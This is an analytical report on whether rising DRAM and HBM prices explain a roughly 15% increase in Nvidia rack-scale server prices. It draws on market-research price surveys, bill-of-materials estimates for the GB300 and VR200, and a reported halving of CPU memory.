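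The shortage also gives Nvidia a reason to raise prices, because a seller that can't meet demand can usually charge more, whatever its costs. Kress said customers' forecasts would double Nvidia's growth, while it had enough supply for about 70% growth, and she expected the shortage to last at least until the end of fiscal 2028. Huang said growth would be "a lot higher" without the shortage. If Nvidia's prices rise by 15% and its costs explain only 6.6 points of that, the rest is closer to a scarcity price than a memory surcharge. But Nvidia has forecast a lower margin, which it probably would not do if it were charging as much as the shortage allowed.

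### Server prices and product mix

The example assumes that Nvidia and the server builders raise prices by the same percentage, but their increases may differ. Suppose Nvidia's trays make up 90% of what a builder spends on a server, and the price of everything else doubles, perhaps because flash drives have become scarce too. That would add 10% to the builder's costs, so Nvidia would have to raise its prices by only 5.6% for the server to cost 15% more. At a 72.5% margin, that increase would add 1.5 to Nvidia's gross profit on the product in the example, instead of 8.4.

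The example also follows a single product, while Nvidia's margin is an average across everything it sells. That average can fall without any change in prices or costs. With hypothetical margins of 75% on Grace Blackwell racks and 70% on Vera Rubin racks, the overall margin would fall from 74% to 71% as Vera Rubin went from 20% of sales to 80%. Kress forecast a fall of about that size. She blamed memory prices, but Nvidia is also selling more Vera Rubin racks, each of which contains more memory than the rack it replaces.

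Revenue per gigawatt, a figure Nvidia often gives to investors, has the same problem. On the August call, Kress said that Nvidia could earn about $40 billion from each gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Vera Rubin, up from $25 billion with Blackwell. The new figure is 60% higher, but it covers more kinds of equipment, including CPUs, several types of networking and chips from Nvidia's partnership with Groq. An operator could pay 60% more per gigawatt without paying a higher price for any product it had bought before.

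Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average system price with its November results. If it published how many VR200 racks it sold each quarter and for how much, anyone could compare the average price before and after February, which would help to separate the effects of price and mix. Unless it does, its accounts for early 2027 will show whether its margin recovered, but not how much of the recovery came from higher prices.

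## Survey data on memory prices and supply

Nvidia does not publish what it pays for memory, so the best outside check on Kress's account comes from market research firms that track the industry. TrendForce, the most widely quoted, estimates how much the contract price of conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) changes each quarter. Its figures imply that this price rose about fivefold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce now expects much smaller rises, but its forecasts put the price in the first quarter of 2027 at 16–27% above its level in the quarter when the August notices became public. These are calendar quarters, which differ from Nvidia's fiscal quarters.

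### How the surveys work

Memory makers and their large customers negotiate in private, so a research firm has to ask the people involved. TrendForce appears to ask both sides. Its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (31 December 2025) covers the inventories held by suppliers and by each main group of buyers, and its price updates mention both suppliers' quotes and customers' orders.

A quarterly contract price applies to deliveries in that quarter. TrendForce publishes the change from the previous quarter as a range five percentage points wide. It issued its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 on 24 September and followed it with monthly contract price reports. Negotiations can run well into the quarter, so a forecast published mid-quarter partly reflects deals already made. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) reported that buyers and sellers were still settling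 fourth-quarter prices on 29 October 2025, four weeks into the quarter.

Counterpoint, another research firm, reports an average selling price, which is the makers' revenue divided by the number of bits they shipped. It put the average for the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per gigabyte, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). This average covers all memory delivered, including memory sold under old contracts. It also depends on the product mix, so it rises when makers sell a larger share of expensive memory, even if every individual price stays the same.

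The two measures can differ widely in a single quarter. TrendForce expected conventional contract prices to rise 45–50% in the fourth quarter of 2025, but Micron's average selling price rose by only about 17%. According to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, Micron had negotiated its contracts earlier than its Korean rivals, before the steepest increases.

Spot prices can change daily, so they usually react to a shortage before contract prices do, but they are a poor guide to what large buyers pay. In January 2026, spot trading in advanced chips had stalled because the chips were too expensive, while shortages kept quotes high, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). Because almost nobody was buying at those prices, they are weak evidence of the cost of an Nvidia rack.

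### Conventional DRAM since late 2025

The table gives TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM. The index is calculated from the midpoint of each latest range, with the third quarter of 2025 set to 100.

| Quarter | Earlier forecast | Latest figure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +8–13% | +45–50% | 148 |
| Q1 2026 | +55–60% | +90–95% | 284 |
| Q2 2026 | | +58–63% | 456 |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | +13–18% | 526 |
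| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | +10–15% | 592 |
| Q1 2027 | | +5–10% | 637 |
| Q2 2027 | | +3–8% | 672 |
| Q3 2027 | | 0–5% | 688 |
| Q4 2027 | | 0–5% | 706 |

TrendForce badly underestimated the start of the rise. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported that TrendForce raised its forecast price increase for the last quarter of 2025 to 18–23% in October and to 45–50% a month later. On 5 January, *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications* (2026), from TrendForce's memory price service DRAMeXchange, forecast an increase of 55–60% for the first quarter of 2026. Four weeks later, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised that forecast to 90–95%.

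Later forecasts were more accurate. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) predicted that contract prices would rise 58–63% that quarter. DRAM makers' revenue then grew 59.5%, to $154.7 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). This growth is consistent with prices rising as predicted and sales volume hardly changing.

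TrendForce forecast that prices for server DRAM, the conventional memory used in servers, would rise 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026. DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) gives two reasons for the slowdown: suppliers had already built expected increases into their second-quarter prices, and several American cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements that limit further rises. TrendForce repeated the figure on 24 August, two days after Bloomberg's story, and expected server DRAM prices to keep rising every quarter through the second half of 2027, though more slowly.

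Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reproduces TrendForce's October table, which contains the closest figures to actual third-quarter results. The estimated price increase for conventional DRAM was 13–18%, unchanged from the July forecast. With HBM included, the estimate was 8–13%.

That second number may be too low. 박 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* that DRAM revenue grew 24.5% in the third quarter, to $192.6 billion. If average prices rose by only 8–13%, the makers must have shipped 10–15% more bits, which is a lot for an industry short of capacity. 박 also reports that TrendForce expects prices to rise less in the fourth quarter than in the third, yet the fourth-quarter forecast including HBM is 15–20%. Either the expected slowdown applies only to conventional DRAM, or the third-quarter increase was higher than the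 October estimate.

Counterpoint's data offer a rough check on the whole series. Counterpoint reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments in bits grew only about 4%. If the 4% is also a year-on-year figure, the average price rose to 4.5 times its earlier level. TrendForce's figures imply 5.3 times for conventional DRAM alone. Counterpoint's figure should be lower because it includes HBM, whose revenue only about doubled.

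EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports the forecasts for 2027 from a TrendForce event in Seoul on 18 November. Together, they imply a price increase of between 8% and 31% over the year. Buyers who budget by the year will see a larger increase, because most of the 2026 increases came too late to affect that whole year. On the index above, the average for 2027 is about 45% higher than the average for 2026.

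Builders that set their prices in August were probably working from second- or third-quarter memory costs. The forecasts compound to a 31–49% increase from the second quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. The effect on a rack's price depends on memory's share of the rack's cost.

Flash memory may get cheaper sooner than RAM. TrendForce expected flash contract prices to rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter of 2026, then stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). The drives in a rack may therefore start to get cheaper just as the new server prices take effect.

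### Low-power DRAM and HBM

TrendForce usually uses "server DRAM" to mean DDR5 modules for ordinary servers. Much less public data is available on the low-power DRAM and HBM in a VR200.

SemiAnalysis estimated that low-power DRAM cost $10.63 per gigabyte in early 2026. If that price had then risen as fast as conventional DRAM in general, it would have reached about $19.70 by the third quarter. This may be too high. Counterpoint found that revenue from low-power DRAM grew by nearly 400% in the year to the third quarter, compared with 500% for DDR, so its price probably rose more slowly. But TrendForce said in March that suppliers were using "catch-up pricing" to narrow the gaps between types of memory, which would raise the price of whichever type had lagged.

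HBM prices change more slowly because buyers negotiate them a year at a time. Nvidia opened talks about 2026 with the three main suppliers in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power. The initial 2026 prices for HBM3E, the version in Blackwell GPUs, were well below those of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. The market shifted in suppliers' favor a few months later. If Nvidia kept some of those initial prices, they would help explain why its margin stayed near 75% for most of 2026 while conventional DRAM prices soared.

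By mid-2026, TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to rise to several times their previous level in 2027 (NewMaxx, 2026, *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM*). In November it gave a range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the version in Rubin GPUs. This is equivalent to $24 to $44 per gigabyte, or roughly $6,900 to $12,700 for the 288 GB on one GPU. The top of the range is 83% above the bottom, so even specialists are unsure what HBM will cost.

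Zafar reports in *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* that DDR5 server modules are now more profitable than HBM, which is why HBM prices have to catch up. Micron has in the past estimated that a gigabit of HBM takes up about three times as much of a silicon wafer as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM. At that ratio, HBM must sell for three times as much per gigabit to bring in the same revenue from a wafer. Three times Counterpoint's average of $1.90 is $5.70, which is above the top of TrendForce's range for HBM4. The comparison is crude, since the $1.90 includes some HBM and the calculation ignores the extra cost of stacking the chips, but it shows why a memory maker can credibly threaten to produce something other than HBM.

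### What Nvidia itself pays

These surveys can't show the prices in Nvidia's contracts, and their averages can hide large differences between buyers. According to 박, long-term agreements with price caps now cover about half of DRAM purchases. If prices rise by an average of 12.5% in a quarter, for example, but caps hold the increase on half of purchases to 5%, prices for the other half must rise by 20%. Nvidia could have contracts with caps, without caps, or both.

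A buyer's price increase also depends on what it was paying before. If Nvidia lost the discount on low-power DRAM that SemiAnalysis assumed, it would pay 57% more for that memory at the next renewal even if the market price had not moved. The change in Nvidia's memory costs could therefore differ from the 5–10% rise forecast for conventional DRAM in early 2027. It depends on the terms of Nvidia's contracts, which can't be determined from its supply commitments.

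### Why supply responds slowly

Prices this high would normally attract more production. One obstacle is that three companies dominate the market. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung (37.8%), SK Hynix (28.7%) and Micron (20.6%) together took 87% of DRAM revenue. The largest newcomer, the Chinese maker CXMT, had 9% by Counterpoint's count, down from 10% the quarter before.

The big memory makers have little reason to add capacity quickly, because building too much can lower the price of all the memory they sell, and a factory is hard to put to another use. In late 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix told investment banks that they would be careful about expanding, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025), which cites the Korean newspaper Hankyung.

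Memory makers can shift existing production towards AI more quickly, but this reduces total memory output. Suppose an industry has 100 wafers, each holding 100 units of ordinary DRAM, and moves ten of them to HBM. If a unit of HBM takes up three times as much wafer as a unit of ordinary DRAM, the industry gives up 1,000 units of ordinary DRAM for about 333 units of HBM. Total output falls by almost 7%, and the supply of ordinary DRAM falls by 10%.

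A shortage of that size can cause very large price rises, because a server can't run without memory and buyers will pay very high prices to finish one. In March, *Forecast* (Pant, 2026), an outlook from the research firm Gartner, linked an undersupply of just 6.3% to a 125% increase in DRAM prices for 2026. That price increase now looks like an underestimate.

New factories are the lasting solution, but building them, installing the equipment and bringing production up to an acceptable quality takes years. Counterpoint expects the most important new plants to start production only in 2028, but TrendForce's July *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) describes new factories at all three makers as coming online. The two may be counting different plants. Until the larger ones open, much of the growth in supply has to come from finer manufacturing processes, which fit more bits on each wafer. HBM output,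 measured in bits, is forecast to grow by 50–60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand.

Suppliers' inventories were also at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. AI has begun to use more conventional memory as well as HBM. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which need more CPUs to run the programs that the models call. It says AI data centres used to install four GPUs for every CPU, but now install two and are moving towards one.

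*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. This can hardly refer to total output, since TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. A month earlier, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) cited the general manager of Team Group, which makes memory modules. The cuts probably apply to module makers and other customers without long-term agreements, who get what is left after cloud companies take their share.

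### What the memory makers report

All three makers' DRAM revenue rose in the third quarter. Samsung's rose 19.4% from the previous quarter, to $72.8 billion, helped by larger shipments of HBM4. SK Hynix's rose 43.4%, to $55.3 billion, and its average price went up more than either rival's because it charged North American cloud companies much more. Micron's rose 10.4%, to $39.8 billion. These are TrendForce's figures, as reported by 박.

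SK Hynix's result is the most relevant to the August notices. It suggests that the long-term contracts American cloud companies signed did not fully protect them. The companies kept ordering extra server modules after negotiating those contracts, and presumably paid current prices for the extra memory.

Micron, which has given the most explicit outlook, expects demand for memory to exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028, according to EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026). Its total sales, including flash, were $54.2 billion in the last quarter of its 2026 financial year, and it forecast $61.5 billion for the next quarter, an increase of 13%. TrendForce's price forecasts would produce roughly that much growth without any increase in volume. Samsung also cites strong server demand and tight capacity.

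Memory makers know their order books better than any outsider, but they are also negotiating multi-year contracts, and a customer who expects a long shortage will accept a higher price. Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, contrasts the makers' claims about the shortage with TrendForce's view that prices will stabilize in 2027 and drop in 2028.

### Whether dearer systems will slow demand

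Hankyung took the opposing view in August, in response to the server notices. It argued that expensive memory, by raising the price of AI systems, could slow the construction of data centres, which would reduce orders for memory and stop its price from rising.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) predicts that capital spending by the major cloud companies will grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If so, for every $100 these companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $93 on memory, and $297 in 2027, including $202 on memory. The amount left for everything else would fall from $105 in 2026 to $95 in 2027.

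Cloud companies are unlikely to spend less on buildings, power, networks and processors in 2027 than in 2026, especially when Nvidia expects its sales to grow by about 75%. Memory accounts for some of what Nvidia charges, but not nearly all of it. Either memory's share will be lower than 68% or total spending will be higher. Otherwise, cloud companies will have to build less than they planned, as Hankyung predicts.

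By July, PC and phone companies were close to the limit of what they could afford, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and PC brands have since cut the storage in their mainstream models. These cuts free some memory for servers, but they also show that demand responds to price.

Among cloud companies, the clearest change since August has come from China. Early in the fourth quarter, some Chinese firms cut the server DRAM purchases they had planned for 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*, which reprints a TrendForce press release. North American companies quickly bought the DRAM the Chinese firms had given up, but their extra orders for flash drives were smaller than the Chinese cuts.

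TrendForce says the Chinese firms reduced their flash orders because they were worried about getting enough GPUs, so high prices do not seem to have caused these cuts. For DRAM more generally, 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports that buying has slowed slightly as companies review their plans for 2027 and 2028. TrendForce attributes this to changes in American policy that could delay data centres, restrictions on where advanced chips can go, and the possibility that Nvidia will change how it finances smaller cloud companies. Demand has weakened a little since August, but there is no good evidence yet that higher server prices are responsible. It would be early to see any, because the new prices have not taken effect.

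Forecasters have nevertheless become more cautious. In August, TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to keep rising through the second half of 2027. By late November, it thought conventional DRAM prices might level off in those months, and it had cut its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, still 69% more than in 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around mid-year. GF Securities, a Chinese broker, has also cut its price forecast for 2027, and its most likely scenario for 2028 is a fall from $16 to $8 per gigabyte, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*.

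In TrendForce's central scenario, contract prices for conventional DRAM first fall in the first quarter of 2028. In its weaker scenario, cloud companies buy fewer servers, companies throughout the supply chain use up their stocks instead of ordering more, and prices first fall in the last quarter of 2027. Even that would be too late to lower the cost of memory in a rack that ships early in the year.

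## Cost estimates for a rack and the share that memory takes

Published cost estimates for a VR200 range from $2.1 million to $9.1 million, mostly because analysts include different things and much less because they disagree about the price of parts. In Morgan Stanley's estimate, the most detailed, the memory beside the CPUs makes up 26% of the price a hyperscaler pays. The price of that memory would have to rise about 58% to raise the price of the rack by 15%.

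### How analysts build a cost model

Analysts estimate the cost of a rack by multiplying the number of each part by an assumed price and adding up the results. For the circuit boards in a VR200, Morgan Stanley assumed 36 compute boards at $1,400 each, 18 midplanes (the boards that replaced most of the cables in each tray) at $1,500, 72 network-card boards at $270 and a few smaller items, for a total of $116,730. These figures come from *VR200 Vera Rubin NVL72 機櫃 BOM 全拆解與 ODM 供應鏈格局* (2026), a Chinese-language summary for stock investors. The part counts are fairly reliable because Nvidia has described the design, but the prices are estimates.

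The bank's total of $7,803,148 is much less exact than it looks. Its biggest assumption is a price of $55,000 for each Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. If the true price were $50,000, the total would fall by $360,000, which is more than the combined cost of the circuit boards, cooling and power supplies.

Estimating what a GPU costs to make is harder still. The research organisation Epoch AI modelled this for the B200, a Blackwell GPU. It assumed that TSMC charges $17,000 for a silicon wafer, that 40–70% of the large chips on it work, and that HBM costs $14–17 per GB. Each GPU needs two of those chips and 192 GB of HBM. Epoch AI also assumed that the packaging step succeeds 65–95% of the time. Each failure destroys the chips and the HBM. At $15 per GB, the HBM for one GPU costs $2,880, but the HBM cost per working GPU is about $3,030 if 95% of packages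 succeed and $4,430 if only 65% do. Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with random values from each range to see how much the total could vary. Reports of the banks' models usually give a single number, so they don't show this uncertainty.

### Nvidia's cost and the buyer's price

Morgan Stanley's analyst Howard Kao estimated that a hyperscaler pays a contract builder about $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell!* (2026). His table is titled "bill of materials", which misled some readers. The Tom's Hardware headline gives the figure as the cost "to build" the rack, though the article describes it as the hyperscaler's cost. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* notes that each item probably includes a large markup.

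The table below groups Kao's items. The most complete copy of them is in the Chinese summary. It is a second-hand source, but its items add up exactly to its total, which matches the total in PC Gamer.

| | GB300 | VR200 | Share of VR200 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their HBM | $2.52 million | $3.96 million | 51% |
| CPU memory | $0.37 million | $2.00 million | 26% |
| Switch and network chips | $0.33 million | $0.72 million | 9% |
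| CPUs | $0.18 million | $0.18 million | 2% |
| Circuit boards, power and cooling | $0.16 million | $0.26 million | 3% |
| Assembly and other parts | $0.44 million | $0.68 million | 9% |
| Total | $3.99 million | $7.80 million | 100% |

GF Securities' total of $2.1 million is probably Nvidia's own cost. If Nvidia spent that much on a rack and earned a gross margin of 73%, it would charge $7.8 million. The two estimates are therefore roughly consistent, even though one is almost four times the other. But TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026) took the GF figure from a Wccftech article about the broker's analysis, and does not specify whose cost it measures.

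In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) of SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia paid about $8 per GB for SOCAMM memory modules in early 2026 and could pay over $13 by the end of the year. They used $10 as a reasonable average and argued that Nvidia could charge a 60% gross margin. A full VR200 rack has 55,296 GB of this memory, so the memory would cost Nvidia about $553,000 and the buyer about $1.38 million.

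Morgan Stanley's estimate of $2.00 million works out to $36.20 per GB. The bank assumed that Nvidia resells the modules at a 70% margin, which implies that Nvidia pays $10.86 per GB. The two firms therefore almost agree on what the memory costs Nvidia, and their $620,000 difference in the buyer's price comes mainly from the markup.

They disagree more about how much the cost rises from one generation to the next. Kao estimates that a VR200 costs 95% more than a GB300. In February, Chu and colleagues put the difference at about 45% per GPU, assuming that Nvidia paid only $6.77 per GB for CPU memory. In July, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimated the full cost of owning and running a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour, 51% more than the $2.36 for a GB300 GPU. The full cost includes electricity and the data centre, so it should rise by a smaller percentage than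 the price of the rack.

Kao's comparison also reflects changes in the hardware, not just in prices. He estimates that the cost of CPU memory rose by 435%, mostly because the quantity roughly tripled, while the price per gigabyte rose by about 80%. Many of the increases that Wallstreetcn lists reflect more or better parts, although its headline says that nearly all components are "seeing price hikes". For example, the VR200 has twice as many NVLink chips as the GB300, and its midplanes are new. Such differences can't explain why the same VR200 would cost more in 2027 than in 2026.

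TrendForce also cites Morgan Stanley as saying that GPUs' share of server costs has fallen from over 80% to roughly half that, or about 40%. Kao's estimates show a smaller drop, from about 65% in the GB200 to 63% in the GB300 and 51% in the VR200. The 80% presumably refers to older servers, and the 40% may be a loose paraphrase of Kao's 51%.

### What counts as memory

News outlets read Morgan Stanley's $2.00 million figure for memory in three ways. Wccftech took it to include the HBM4 on the GPUs. Tom's Hardware thought it covered CPU memory and about $1 million of flash drives. The Chinese summary labels it as SOCAMM only, and the arithmetic supports this, since the 288 modules in a full rack cost $2,001,600 at $6,950 each. Tom's Hardware included flash partly because 54 TB of memory at $10 per GB comes to only $540,000, but Nvidia's 70% margin is enough to explain the difference. Kao's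 "other" parts total $623,000, so he either left out most of the flash or priced it much lower than Tom's Hardware did.

His table counts HBM in the GPU price, so 26% understates how much of the rack's price depends on memory. Zafar reports that the bank Bernstein said Morgan Stanley's total rested on "stale memory prices", because Bernstein could reproduce a similar figure by pricing HBM4 at about $16.60 per GB. Bernstein expected HBM4 to cost $53 per GB in 2027, which would raise the price of the rack to as much as $9.1 million, including $3.2 million of memory and storage.

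A VR200 rack has 20,736 GB of HBM. That memory costs $344,000 at $16.60 per GB and $1.1 million at $53. TrendForce's more recent price range for HBM4 in 2027, equivalent to $24–44 per GB, would put the cost at $0.5–0.9 million, so Bernstein's estimate looks high.

The highest published estimate of memory's share of cost is 62%, from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher*. It applies to a Superchip, the board that carries two GPUs and one CPU, and not to the whole rack. The estimated cost of the board is $38,902, including $24,297 of memory. These figures appear to exclude Nvidia's margin, and they leave out the switches, power and cooling, so memory takes a larger share. The memory total also seems to be wrong, because it adds the HBM for only one of the two GPUs ($4,943) to the CPU's memory ($19,355). Including the second GPU's HBM would raise memory's share to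 67%.

GF Securities' 29% has a different problem. According to TrendForce, memory would reach that share if Nvidia did not reduce the amount in the rack. But 29% of $2.1 million is $609,000, and GF put the original CPU memory alone at $1.2 million. Its estimate for half the memory, $586,000, is a much closer match. The 29% therefore probably describes the rack after the reduction, without HBM. (HBM4 at $29 per GB would also cost about $609,000, so GF could have meant that instead.)

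If the first reading is right, CPU memory would make up about 44% of Nvidia's cost for the original rack, 28% with half the memory and 16% with a quarter. Nvidia reportedly prefers a share of 20%, which would explain why GF also priced a rack with a quarter of the memory.

| Estimate | What it measures | Total | Memory's share | Is HBM in that share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GF Securities | Probably Nvidia's cost of a rack | $2.1 million | 29% | Probably not |
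| Morgan Stanley | Hyperscaler's price for a rack | $7.8 million | 26% | No |
| Bernstein | Buyer's price with 2027 HBM | Up to $9.1 million | 35%, with storage | Apparently |
| Digital Citizen | Cost of one Superchip | $38,902 | 62% | For one GPU of two |

### The reported cut in CPU memory

On 4 June, SemiAnalysis told its subscribers that Nvidia would replace the 192 GB SOCAMM modules in the VR200 with 96 GB ones. This would cut the CPU memory in a rack from about 55 TB to 28 TB, still more than in a GB300, and leave the HBM4 at 20.7 TB. TrendForce and the Korean trade publication The Elec reported the same change within days, according to *Why NVIDIA Halved the Middle Memory* (Nutty, 2026).

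TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) attributes the cut to short supply. In their early plans for 2027, the three big memory makers allocated Nvidia only about 60% of the low-power DRAM it needed. With 60% of the memory required for 100 full-memory CPUs, Nvidia could build 60 of them, or 120 with half the memory each. Nvidia wants more CPUs partly because it also plans to sell racks that contain only CPUs.

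GF Securities says the cut is also meant to reduce costs. Both motives are plausible, but they would affect the memory market differently. If supply is the main constraint, Nvidia will still buy all the memory it can get, and the smaller modules will do little to lower prices.

The cut seems likely for many racks but is unconfirmed. TrendForce's analysts wrote in June that Nvidia "has decided" on it, but the firm's news desk wrote in July that Nvidia "may" do it. Nutty noted that neither Nvidia nor the memory makers had confirmed the change by mid-June. Bloomberg's sources said in August that the price increase would depend on the memory configuration, which suggests that Nvidia still offered more than one.

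Halving the CPU memory would save Nvidia an estimated $614,000 per rack at GF's memory prices, or about $276,000 at SemiAnalysis's $10 per GB. The buyer would save an estimated $1.0 million at Morgan Stanley's resale price, which would take the rack from $7.8 million to $6.8 million. If the price then rose 15%, the rack would cost $7.8 million again, so a hyperscaler could end up paying roughly what the bank expected in May but getting half the CPU memory.

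The GPUs should generate text at the same speed for conversations whose KV cache is already in HBM, but the CPU memory has less room for the caches of paused conversations. If each long conversation's cache takes up 20 GB, for example, and nothing else uses the CPU memory, 1,536 GB holds 76 caches and 768 GB holds 38. Caches that don't fit have to go to slower flash drives, or the GPUs have to process the text again.

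The practical effect of this is unknown. Ibarra and colleagues list CPU memory among the advantages that suit Rubin to models with trillions of parameters. The first public Rubin benchmark, which the cloud company CoreWeave published in July, would probably not have shown a loss, because it used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000 and so had no paused conversations to store. Ibarra and colleagues are working with Nvidia, AMD and others on a benchmark of longer, multi-step tasks, which should depend more on CPU memory.

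### Whether memory alone explains 15%

If memory makes up a share *s* of a rack's price and memory prices rise by *r* while everything else stays the same, the rack's price rises by *s* × *r*. With a share of 25%, memory prices would have to rise by 60% to raise the rack's price by 15%, and by 68% to raise it by 17%.

When the notices went out, TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise by 13–18% in the third quarter. Three quarters at that pace would raise DRAM prices by 44–64% and the price of the rack by 11–16%. A builder that made this calculation in August could easily have arrived at "more than 15%" for some configurations. But TrendForce now expects conventional DRAM prices to rise more slowly, by 31–49% between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. The table applies both ranges to three racks, using Morgan Stanley's prices.

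| | CPU memory's share of price | Memory increase needed for 15% | Rack increase if memory rises 31–49% | Rack increase if memory rises 44–64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 9% | 160% | 3–5% | 4–6% |
| VR200 with half the CPU memory | 15% | 102% | 4–7% | 7–9% |
| VR200 with full CPU memory | 26% | 58% | 8–13% | 11–16% |

Only the VR200 with full memory reaches 15%, and only near the top of the older range. CPU memory can't explain a 15% increase for the GB300, although Bloomberg named Grace Blackwell systems among those affected.

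HBM could explain more of the price increase. The GB300 has as much HBM as the VR200 but sells for about half the price, so a rise in HBM prices has a larger percentage effect on it. Before any markup, an extra $10 per GB adds $207,000 to the cost of either rack, or 2.7% of the VR200's price and 5.2% of the GB300's.

Nvidia's markup matters as much as the price of memory. The *s* × *r* formula assumes that Nvidia keeps the same percentage margin on memory. Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia pays only about $600,000 for the CPU memory it sells for $2.00 million. If that cost rose by 60%, or $360,000, and Nvidia passed on only the increase, the price of the rack would rise by 4.6%. It would rise by 15% if Nvidia instead raised its own price for the memory by 60%, which would add $1.2 million.

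It is therefore more informative to compare the increase with Nvidia's extra costs in dollars. Suppose the price that Nvidia pays for CPU memory goes from $8–10 to $13 per GB, and the price of HBM4 goes from $16.60 to between $24 and $44. For a VR200 with full memory, the extra cost would be:

- $166,000 to $276,000 for CPU memory
- $153,000 to $568,000 for HBM
- $319,000 to $845,000 in total, or 4–11% of a $7.8 million price

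Halving the CPU memory changes the result only slightly, to 3–10%, because the rack is cheaper too. On these assumptions, memory costs alone fall short of 15%.

The extra cost of memory could reach 15% of a rack's price at the highest published memory prices. GF Securities' estimate of $1.2 million for the original CPU memory works out to almost $22 per GB. If Nvidia's cost rose from $10 per GB to that level, and HBM4 reached $44, the extra cost would be about $1.2 million, or just over 15% of the rack's price. But GF's figure is far above SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2026, and Nvidia probably pays less than most buyers.

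More moderate memory prices are enough to explain the increase if Nvidia adds a markup. Nvidia's margin forecast implies that it would charge about $2.26 for each extra dollar of cost if its prices rose by 15%. At that rate, the extra $319,000 to $845,000 would raise the price of a VR200 by 9–24%. So memory can account for the whole increase, but probably only if Nvidia makes a profit on the extra cost.

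### Other parts and other motives

Other components and the contract builder's charge are too small a part of the price to explain much of the increase. Circuit boards, power and cooling make up about 3% of the price of a VR200, so a 30% increase in all of them would add about 1%. Switch and network chips make up 9%, so a 20% increase would add a little under 2%. Morgan Stanley estimates the builder's charge at about $150,000, or 1.9% of the price, so doubling it would add less than 2%.

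TSMC could charge more for wafers and packaging, but these are a modest part of the cost of a chip. Epoch AI estimated how much Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the components of their AI chips. HBM's share of that spending grew from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, when logic chips made up 13% and packaging 15%. If the same proportions hold for Rubin, with $344,000 of HBM in a rack, a 20% increase in the price of both logic chips and packaging would cost Nvidia about $31,000 per rack, or 0.4% of the rack's price. In May, Nishball and colleagues wrote that TSMC had kept its prices fairly stable, even though they expected demand for its most advanced process to exceed capacity in the second half of the year.

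The strongest alternative explanation to memory is a higher price for the GPUs. They account for half the price of a VR200, so a 10% increase in their price would add 5% to the total, even if Nvidia's costs had not changed. Nishball and colleagues argued that Nvidia was charging far less than customers would pay. They estimated that it could raise server prices by about 40% and still keep the cost per unit of computing below its long-run trend.

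They also thought memory was the best place to charge more. Nvidia can quote SOCAMM modules separately, unlike the memory soldered to Grace boards, and regulators worry less about its power over memory prices than over GPU prices. If Nvidia followed this strategy, the increase would vary with the amount of memory in the server, as Bloomberg's sources said it did. This weakens the pattern as evidence of rising costs, because a larger markup on the same memory would produce it too.

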